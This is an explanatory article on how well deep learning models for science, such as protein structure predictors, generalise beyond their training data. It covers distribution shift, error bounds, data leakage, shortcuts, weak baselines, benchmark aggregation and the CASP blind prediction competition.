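# Out-of-distribution generalisation of deep learning models for scientific prediction

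## What does it mean for a scientific prediction to lie outside the training data?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to predict correctly on cases unlike its training examples. Deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers and up to billions of adjustable numbers, now predict protein shapes, drug binding, the weather, material properties and cell behaviour. They often score well on cases whose answers are known, but scientists mostly want predictions for cases nobody has measured yet. Whether a good score carries over to those cases depends a great deal on how they differ from the training examples.

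Proteins are a good first example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Its sequence is the order of those amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply. Its structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space, and measuring it can take months of laboratory work. Models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predict the structure from the sequence.

Such a model rarely works from one sequence alone. Because proteins descend from common ancestors, a database search usually finds many relatives, which software aligns position by position into a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together across the family, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the model can use that clue. A relative with a measured structure can also serve as a template, a guide to the overall shape.

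Now suppose a researcher enters a protein with no known relatives, from some little-studied virus. The alignment has a single row and there is no template. The physics of folding is the same, and the input is still a string of the same twenty letters, but the model lacks the information that its accuracy on other proteins depended on.

### Training distribution and target distribution

Modellers fit a network to training examples, each pairing an input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, and then score it on test examples held out from fitting. The score is a fair estimate of later performance if the training, test and later examples are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

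Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the target distribution, from which the cases in actual use come. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the penalty when the model $f$ predicts $f(x)$ and the truth is $y$. The expected errors are

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

A test set from $P$ estimates $R_P$, but the scientist wants $R_Q$. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the difference between them as a separate term: $R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$. Classical learning theory addresses how well a finite sample from $P$ represents $P$ and does not bound $\Delta$.

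Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so $p(x)\neq q(x)$, but the relation between input and answer, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) tests neural networks that stand in for slow numerical simulations. One task used a pair of diffusion-reaction equations, which describe how two substances spread and react to form patterns. The training simulations started from random noise, and the out-of-distribution tests started from regular geometric shapes. This is covariate shift because the starting conditions changed while the equations stayed the same. On these tests, the errors of two purely data-driven networks grew by orders of magnitude.

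Wei and colleagues also varied the parameters of a heat equation. If a network's only input is the starting temperature at each point, a change in the material's conductivity is concept shift, because the same starting temperatures then lead to different later ones. Adding conductivity to the inputs makes the same change covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller includes in $x$. Protein models have this ambiguity too, because a protein's shape can depend on acidity or on what is bound to it, and the sequence contains neither.

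Covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the laws stay the same, can ruin a model's accuracy even on inputs of a familiar kind. Zhao gives a toy example with two input features. One always determines the answer. The other tends to agree with the answer, but how often it does so varies between environments. If the second feature agrees with the answer 95 percent of the time in training, a network that relies on it, perhaps because it is easier to extract, will be 95 percent accurate on every test from $P$. In an environment where the agreement is 10 percent, the network's accuracy will be 10 percent, although the true rule is the same.

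### Reweighting the training cases

If only the inputs have shifted, there is an obvious repair: count each training case more heavily the more common its kind is in the target distribution. Because $q(x)=p(x)\cdot q(x)/p(x)$,

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the method to Shimodaira's work in 2000. The method is attractive because its weights depend only on the inputs, so it needs no labels from $Q$.

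Suppose 90 percent of the training proteins dissolve in water and 10 percent sit in cell membranes, while the target is split evenly between the two. If the model gets 5 percent of the soluble proteins and 30 percent of the membrane proteins wrong, its error under $P$ is 7.5 percent. The weights are $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for soluble proteins and $0.5/0.1=5$ for membrane proteins, so the reweighted error is $2.5+15=17.5$ percent, which is the correct error for the target.

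If the training set contains no membrane proteins, the correction fails. In that case $p(x)=0$ for half of the target, so the ratio is undefined there, and the sum over the training cases is 2.5 percent no matter how badly the model does on the missing half. The identity requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$, a condition that *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) states at the outset.

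Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee accurate predictions on inputs that have no probability under the training distribution $P$. Zhao gives a short proof. Let $A$ be a region of inputs with no probability under $P$ and some under the test distribution $Q$. Two worlds could have the same yes-or-no answers outside $A$ and opposite answers inside it. Both would produce identical training data, so any learning procedure would return the same model in both. Each of the model's predictions inside $A$ is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one world the model errs on half or more of $A$.

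One might object that the proof allows the truth to be arbitrarily adversarial. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the truth is not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. That seems right, but it is an assumption about the world that cannot come from the training data. Physics can sometimes provide such an assumption. The solver that Wei and colleagues propose refits its last layer to each new problem so that the output obeys the governing equation, though few problems in biology have such a compact equation. On the geometric starting shapes, the solver's root-mean-square error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046.

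Thin coverage is also a problem, though a less absolute one. When $p(x)$ is tiny, the weight is huge, and a few training cases, or even one, can dominate the estimate. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) cites the standard requirement for a finite-sample guarantee, that the average squared weight $\mathbb{E}_P[(q(x)/p(x))^2]$ be finite, and adds that real problems often violate it. Even a simple shift can violate it. If $x$ is normally distributed in both training and use, with the same mean but twice the variance in use, the average is infinite even though $p(x)$ is never zero.

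Knowing the importance weights exactly does not guarantee that correcting for the shift will help. In the simulations of *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an estimator that ignored the shift could beat the corrected ones even when the correction used the true density ratio.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known attempt to limit $R_Q$ is a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that answer yes or no. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the learning method could return, and let $\varepsilon_P(h)$ and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ under the two distributions. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

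$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The term $\varepsilon_P(h)$ is the ordinary error that a conventional test set estimates. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are, as judged by disagreements between classifiers:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr\nolimits_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\bigr| .$$

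It is large if some pair of classifiers agree on nearly all training inputs but disagree on many target inputs, because the training data then cannot be used to tell which of the two is right on the target. The term $\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[\varepsilon_P(h)+\varepsilon_Q(h)]$ is the combined error of $h^*$, the classifier with the lowest total error on the two distributions. It is large when the input-output relation has changed so much that no single classifier does well on both.

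The proof adds three inequalities. The error of $h$ on the target is at most the error of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree there. That disagreement rate exceeds the one on the training distribution by at most half the divergence. On the training distribution, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

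The theorem's bound is hard to calculate in practice. Computing $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled cases from $Q$, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, and a scientist with enough of those could measure the error directly. The divergence needs no labels, but Rosenfeld and Garg describe it as often intractable, because it involves a search over all pairs of classifiers, and they describe the resulting bounds as usually vacuous. If some pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees on every target input and no training input, half the divergence equals 1, and the upper limit on the error rate is then above 100 percent. This is likely precisely when the cases are scientifically new. For example, counting the rows of the alignment is enough to separate proteins without relatives from the rest.

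Finite samples add a further cost. The version of the theorem for $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution includes the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. With $d$ and $m$ both at one million the term is about 21.5, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. (None of this means that the model does badly on $Q$. An empty bound is compatible with excellent predictions.)

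*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) largely rules out a sharper theorem that drops one of the awkward terms. It considers three assumptions: that the inputs are similar, that some classifier does well on both distributions, and that the shift is purely covariate. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions do not suffice for any learning method that lacks labelled target cases. The paper also gives pairs of problems that look identical from the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

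The remaining option is to estimate the error under an assumption one is willing to defend. Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, a critic, to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target inputs. They assume that the true labels differ from the model's predictions no more than the critic's do. On eleven image benchmarks, this gave an upper limit on the error that held in about 99 percent of the shifts, compared with 12 to 30 percent for the estimates of four earlier methods. The limit was less accurate, however, off by 15 percentage points on average compared with 7 to 11 for the other methods. It held in only 75 percent of the shifts when the networks had been trained to make training and target inputs look alike, which undermines the assumption.

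In a larger comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts.

All these methods need a batch of inputs from $Q$. A biologist with only one protein has no batch, and a single protein does not determine which distribution it came from. The same protein belongs to several groups, such as viral proteins, proteins without relatives and proteins sequenced this year, and the model may have a different error rate on each. People tend to call a single case novel instead of referring to a distribution.

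### Four meanings of "novel"

The easiest criterion to check is date. A protein structure that nobody had measured by the training cut-off cannot have been a training example. Blind competitions such as CASP, the two-yearly contest in structure prediction, rely on this. But laboratories keep returning to the same proteins, so a structure measured last month may be nearly identical to one measured ten years ago.

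Another meaning is dissimilarity by a stated measure. For two proteins the usual measure is the percentage of positions with the same amino acid once the sequences are aligned, and for two small molecules it is the share of chemical fragments they have in common. Structures call for a distance in space. The standard one is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. With $N$ atoms at positions $a_i$ in one structure and $b_i$ in the other, after laying one over the other as closely as possible,

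$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert a_i-b_i\rVert^2}.$$

The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre; a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Researchers use the same formula to compare a prediction with the measured structure. Because the formula squares the distances, one badly misplaced loop can give an otherwise good prediction a poor score.

Whether a protein counts as novel can depend on the measure of similarity. Some proteins with almost no detectable sequence similarity fold into nearly the same shape, so a protein can be unlike the training data in sequence but similar to it in structure. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 add more ways for a case to be new, because they predict a protein's structure together with the molecules bound to it. These include the position and orientation (the pose) of small molecules, called ligands. The protein,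 the ligand or the binding site may be new, or only the combination of a well-studied protein and a well-studied ligand.

A third meaning is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the region made up of all their weighted averages, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. On a common definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates otherwise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and found that almost every test point in high dimensions lies outside the hull.

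They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. For $d=100$ that threshold is around ten trillion points, and even a thumbnail photograph has about three thousand dimensions. Using a network's internal features instead does not help much. With ten randomly chosen features of a trained image network, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26 percent with twenty features and 1 percent with thirty.

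Yet such test images come from much the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that high-dimensional data in general concentrate near the edge of the region they occupy, so even a new sample from the training distribution will tend to fall outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises.

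Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of coordinates. If data lie along a curve that winds through many dimensions, a new point on the curve halfway between two neighbours is off the straight line joining them and may well be outside the hull, but it is still between them along the curve. Small image networks kept their accuracy when their last hidden layer was compressed to eight numbers, or even four, and in those few coordinates most test points were inside the hull. Even then, hull membership was a poor guide to accuracy, and closeness to individual training points was a better one. That favours dissimilarity over the hull as a working notion of novelty, at least for handwritten digits and small images, though neither experiment shows which coordinates matter for a protein.

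A case can also be novel because it depends on a mechanism that was absent from the training data. Most drugs bind to their target protein through many weak contacts, but some form a chemical bond with it. A model trained only on the first kind may be given a bond-forming molecule that differs from a training molecule by only a few atoms. That molecule is similar to the training data when measured by fragment overlap, even though it binds by a new mechanism.

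The protein without relatives is nearly the opposite case. It may have been in the databases for years, and it folds under the same physics as every other protein, but its sequence resembles no other. At the other extreme, biochemists have engineered pairs of proteins that differ in a single amino acid and fold into different shapes. If one of the pair were in the training set, any threshold on sequence similarity would class the other as familiar.

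## Why can a benchmark score overstate accuracy on new cases?

Researchers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with known answers and a scoring rule. The headline score is usually an average over the cases, so it depends on which cases are included as well as on the model.

Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of familiar cases and 20 percent of novel ones. If 90 percent of a benchmark's cases are familiar, the score will be

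$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.20=0.875,$$

or 87.5 percent. In an application where 90 percent of the cases are novel, the same model's accuracy will be $0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.20=0.275$, or 27.5 percent. Nobody needs to have made a mistake for this to happen, because the score may be a correct estimate of accuracy on the training distribution.

The mix of cases can also change which model scores higher. A second model that is right on 90 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of novel ones would score 86 percent on the benchmark, slightly below the first model. In the application it would score 54 percent, nearly twice the first model's score.

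One remedy is to score familiar and novel cases separately. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark for models of drug binding, does this by grouping its cases by their similarity to the training data. This requires knowing which cases are familiar, and mistakes in preparing the data often hide that.

### Leakage and near-duplicates

Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model through the training data, the input features or the choice of model. The simplest form is a test case that also appears in the training set.

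Other forms of leakage are harder to notice. Suppose a researcher has 20,000 gene measurements for each of 100 patients, keeps the 50 genes that correlate best with the diagnosis, and then divides the patients into training and test groups. With so many genes, some correlate with the diagnosis by chance. Because the selection used the test patients' data, these chance correlations hold in the test group too, and the model can score well even if no gene has anything to do with the disease. A feature can also reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

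Near-duplicates cause leakage even without exact copies, because a model can do well on a test case that closely resembles a training case by repeating the answer it learned for the training case. Suppose each patient in a brain-scan dataset contributes ten image slices, and a researcher independently assigns each slice to the training set with probability 80 percent. The chance that a given test slice has none of its nine siblings in the training set is $0.2^9$, about one in two million. Randomly splitting a protein dataset causes the same problem, since it puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets.

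The usual protection is a similarity split, which keeps every test case below a stated similarity to every training case. For scans, it is enough to keep all of a patient's images in the same set. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites a comparison by Yagis and colleagues on a single dataset, where accuracy was 94 percent when they split by slice and 66 percent when they split by patient. Only 2 of the 44 studies in the same paper met all three of its criteria for credible reporting.

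Kapoor and Narayanan's survey is the best-known attempt to find out how common leakage is. They collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had checked machine learning work in their own field. Together the reviews identified errors in 294 papers, and all 22 found leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read only the articles, not the code. The total is also not a rate, because the survey collected only reviews that had found errors. Their definition of leakage is broad and includes test sets that misrepresent the population of interest, such as one in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

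Of 12 papers on civil war prediction, 4 compared complex models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that is decades old, and reported a large advantage for the complex models. Researchers who checked these four papers found leakage in all of them. In one, for example, missing values had been filled in using the training and test data together. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

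By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, which together described pitfalls affecting 648 papers. The share of papers with pitfalls ranged from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. That month, 19 researchers proposed 32 practices to prevent such errors (Lyon, 2024, *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*).

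Later reviews report mixed results on leakage. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* found that 25 of 40 studies had selected features or filled in missing data before splitting the data into training and test sets. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found a low risk of leakage in 85 of 91 studies, though the reviewers could judge only by what each paper said about its methods. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) warn that leaky results can also enter meta-analyses, and discuss one on brain scans and depression treatment.

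It is harder to establish how much leakage inflates accuracy than to show that it does. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* compares published results from models that detect schizophrenia in recordings of brain activity. The median accuracy was 97 percent for the 74 evaluations with leakage and 86 percent for the 25 without, but the two groups came from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

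Training the same models on the same images under two splits is a cleaner test. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* did this for brain tumour scans and found that accuracy was inflated by 3 to 8 percentage points. The drop in accuracy came from images that had a copy or another scan of the same patient in the training data, while accuracy on other images barely changed on average. The study's first version estimated the inflation at less than half a point because it compared leaked and clean test images that also came from different sources. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compares leaked with clean questions about tissue slides and also finds gaps of 3 to 8 points. Its estimate is less reliable for the same reason, and one of its comparisons has only 14 clean questions.

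### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer only within the data collected, like the unreliable feature in Zhao's toy example. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes another example, in which a model trained on photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand may classify any animal on green grass as a cow.

Properly separating training and test data does not reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. If a model identifies cows by the pasture behind them, it will still get the test photographs right when they come from the same collection as the training photographs, because those cows stand on pasture too. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays that did not generalise to another's because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Inspecting the images may not reveal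 the shortcut either, since some predictive features are invisible to people.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a network may rely on the background of an image even when the animal is easy to recognise. They analysed simple linear classifiers and found two ways in which ordinary training leads these classifiers to rely on an unreliable feature, even on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. One depends on the geometry of the data and the other on its statistics.

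### Underspecification

The training data sometimes do not determine which features a model will use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently when the data distribution shifts, and their benchmark scores give no reason to prefer one to another.

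*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports results on Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models classify each image by whether it contains tumour, and the final test uses images from a hospital that is absent from the training data and has its own staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent.

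This is why the Ben-David bound is so loose. Two models that are each right on 95 percent of the familiar images disagree on at most 10 percent of them. If one model is still 95 percent accurate at the new hospital and the other falls to 50 percent, they must disagree on at least 45 percent of the images there. The divergence term $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is therefore at least 0.35, and the bound has to be high enough to hold for the worse model.

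The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs does not explain all of it. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it. Part of it may come from the test set, which has fewer independent cases than images because many images from the same slide are nearly alike. In a simulation with small photographs, adding such redundancy to the test set increased the spread much more than adding it to the training set.

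### Weak baselines

A correct score can still exaggerate progress if the new model is compared with a weak method, or baseline. Scientists who apply the model want to know whether it does better than the best existing method.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines comparisons between machine learning and standard numerical solvers for the equations that describe fluids. These solvers divide space into a grid and compute the flow step by step. A trained network may give an approximate answer faster, but a standard solver can also run faster, though less accurately, on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim therefore consider a comparison fair only if it is made at equal accuracy or equal running time and uses an efficient numerical method. Without the first condition, a solver could appear orders of magnitude faster just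 because it was run on a coarser grid.

Researchers searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to outperform the standard solver. Sixty of those 76 (79 percent) used a weak baseline, while 2 made doubtful comparisons and 14 made fair ones. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

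McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The speed-up reported in the most cited article fell from as much as a thousandfold to sevenfold. In another article, a thousandfold advantage became a tenfold disadvantage.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of selective reporting. Physics-informed neural networks, popular solvers trained to satisfy the equation, are known to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 5 of 60 randomly chosen articles using these networks mentioned efficiency relative to standard solvers in the abstract, whereas 61 of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage did so. McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence, not proof, of reporting bias. Their ratings of the baselines also rest partly on their own judgement of which numerical methods are efficient.

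Their figures cover the literature on fluid equations up to early 2023, so they do not measure how good current solvers are. The problem has since appeared in other fields, including biology, where simple linear baselines have matched deep networks at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. It had appeared earlier in research on out-of-distribution generalisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the methods designed to cope with new environments. In 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that no such method had yet shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

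### Do benchmark scores rank models correctly?

A benchmark that overstates accuracy could still be useful for choosing between models if the model with the higher score is also better on new cases. The invented pair of models above shows that the higher-scoring model need not be better on new cases, but how often this happens has to be measured.

Miller and colleagues tested it with more than 3,000 trained models. They measured each model's accuracy on data from its training distribution $P$ and on a shifted distribution $Q$, then plotted one against the other. For many shifts the points lay close to a line,

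$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. The accuracies under $Q$ were often much lower, but with a positive slope $a$ the order of the models stayed largely the same.

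The fit was very tight for a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set ($R^2=0.996$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and for satellite images from later years ($R^2=0.984$). For animal photographs from cameras in new places, $R^2$ was 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. The Camelyon17 results did not follow a precise line. These are all image tasks, so the result may not hold for proteins or weather.

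The paper offers a simple theory of when a line should appear. Suppose there are two classes, $y=\pm1$, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert))$. Let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting gives

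$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies near the same line. For example, with $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, a classifier with 99 percent accuracy drops to about 95 percent, and one with 90 percent accuracy drops to about 82 percent.

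The argument requires the shift to be independent of what the models have learned. That is doubtful if the shift reverses a shortcut, because models trained on the same data have probably learned the same shortcut. The theory also requires the noise to keep its shape, which Miller and colleagues tested on small photographs. The fit was poor ($R^2=0.44$) when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, but good ($R^2=0.93$) when the noise varied in the same directions as the photographs.

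Higher benchmark scores can even go with lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks show a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy because of how the benchmarks are built. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut, and under those conditions the correlation disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed it, which suggests that these datasets contain few such shifts. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations.

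A benchmark score may also overstate accuracy on new cases because it averages over the whole test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to say whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of test images on which this correlation was as low as possible. They found one of 55,000 images, 77 percent of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. On those images, models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate.

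Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, because a search among so many images might find a subset with a negative correlation by luck. The result also held when the two groups had different architectures, although the correlation changed in strength. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. These checks make a chance result unlikely, at least for the X-rays. However, the effect varies a good deal between datasets. On a benchmark that tests models on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6 percent of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive trend is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the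 published abstract they wrote only that it "can be".

Such failures are hard to anticipate for a particular patient. One category of abnormality around the lungs appeared in 68 percent of a selected set of X-rays and 61 percent of X-rays overall, a difference far too small to identify the affected patients. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the test images least similar to the training images, as measured by the internal features of another trained network. The correlation on those images often stayed positive, so splitting the data by that measure would have missed the failures.

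## How do blind prediction competitions work, and what has CASP found?

One way to keep the answers out of a model is to test it on cases whose answers are known only to a laboratory. A blind prediction is one submitted before the predictor has access to the answer. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has collected blind predictions of biomolecular structures every two years since 1994. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, says that the early rounds tested whether the methods were useful at all. The main question now is how close the field is to not needing experiments.

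### A round, step by step

Laboratories that expect to publish a new structure soon supply the targets for each round. In CASP16, the 2024 round, 56 experimental groups supplied 101 targets. The organisers release each target's sequence. If the target is a complex, meaning several chains bound together, they have traditionally also released its stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain. Predictors submit up to five structures per target and mark one as their first choice. Automatic servers usually have about three days, and teams of people have longer. In CASP16, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions.

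Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured coordinates. In the seventeenth round, assessors cannot compete in the parts they judge, and predictors must not contact them directly (CASP, 2026).

Many proteins consist of domains, compact parts that fold more or less separately, and the assessors sometimes score these parts individually. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored neighbouring domains as one unit only if most groups could predict how the domains sit relative to each other. This rule takes some of the hardest errors out of the score. The organisers justify it by arguing that the joint was probably flexible in all but two of the places where a protein was split, so there may have been no single correct arrangement to predict.

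Blind prediction prevents the simplest kind of leakage, because nobody can train a model on an unpublished structure or tune it against the test answers. Weak baselines are also less of a problem, because every group predicts the same targets and the assessors score standard programs alongside the new ones. Groups cannot easily hide their failures, because CASP publishes all the predictions and its usual rankings penalise missed targets.

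Blind targets can still closely resemble published proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a target made of human protein chains stacked into a filament. The public database already held several related structures that shared more than half of its amino acids and covered nearly its whole length. Most groups still got the overall arrangement wrong, so a close relative does not guarantee an easy target. Shortcuts can also go undetected, because one that works on ordinary published proteins will probably work on ordinary unpublished ones. The mix of familiar and novel targets depends on what laboratories are measuring that year.

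### The GDT_TS score

For single proteins, CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Let $P_k$ be the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within $k$ ångströms of its measured position, once the prediction has been laid over the measured structure to make that percentage as high as possible. Then

$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4},$$

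which runs from 0 to 100.

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids. One prediction places 90 of them 0.5 Å from their true positions and the other ten, all in a loose tail, 20 Å away. All four percentages are 90, so the GDT_TS is 90. A second prediction places every amino acid 3 Å away, in scattered directions. Its $P_1$ and $P_2$ are 0 and its $P_4$ and $P_8$ are 100, so its GDT_TS is 50. However, the second prediction has the better RMSD. With the same overlay, its RMSD is 3 Å, compared with $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5^2+0.1\times20^2}\approx6.3$ Å for the first. GDT_TS therefore suits a biologist who wants to know how much of the protein is right, but it doesn't rise when the tail is only slightly less wrong.

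### From CASP13 to CASP15

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. In a blog post that year, Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, reported a "broad sense of existential angst" among researchers in the field, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The model was still far from replacing experiments. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* gives rough accuracy figures of up to 60 percent for the systems before AlphaFold 2, including the first AlphaFold, and almost 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. These figures are not GDT_TS scores.

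AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14 in 2020. The best predictions for each target in that round, taken across all groups, had a median GDT_TS above 90 and a mean only slightly below. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider many of these structures about as close to the measured ones as experimental uncertainty allows.

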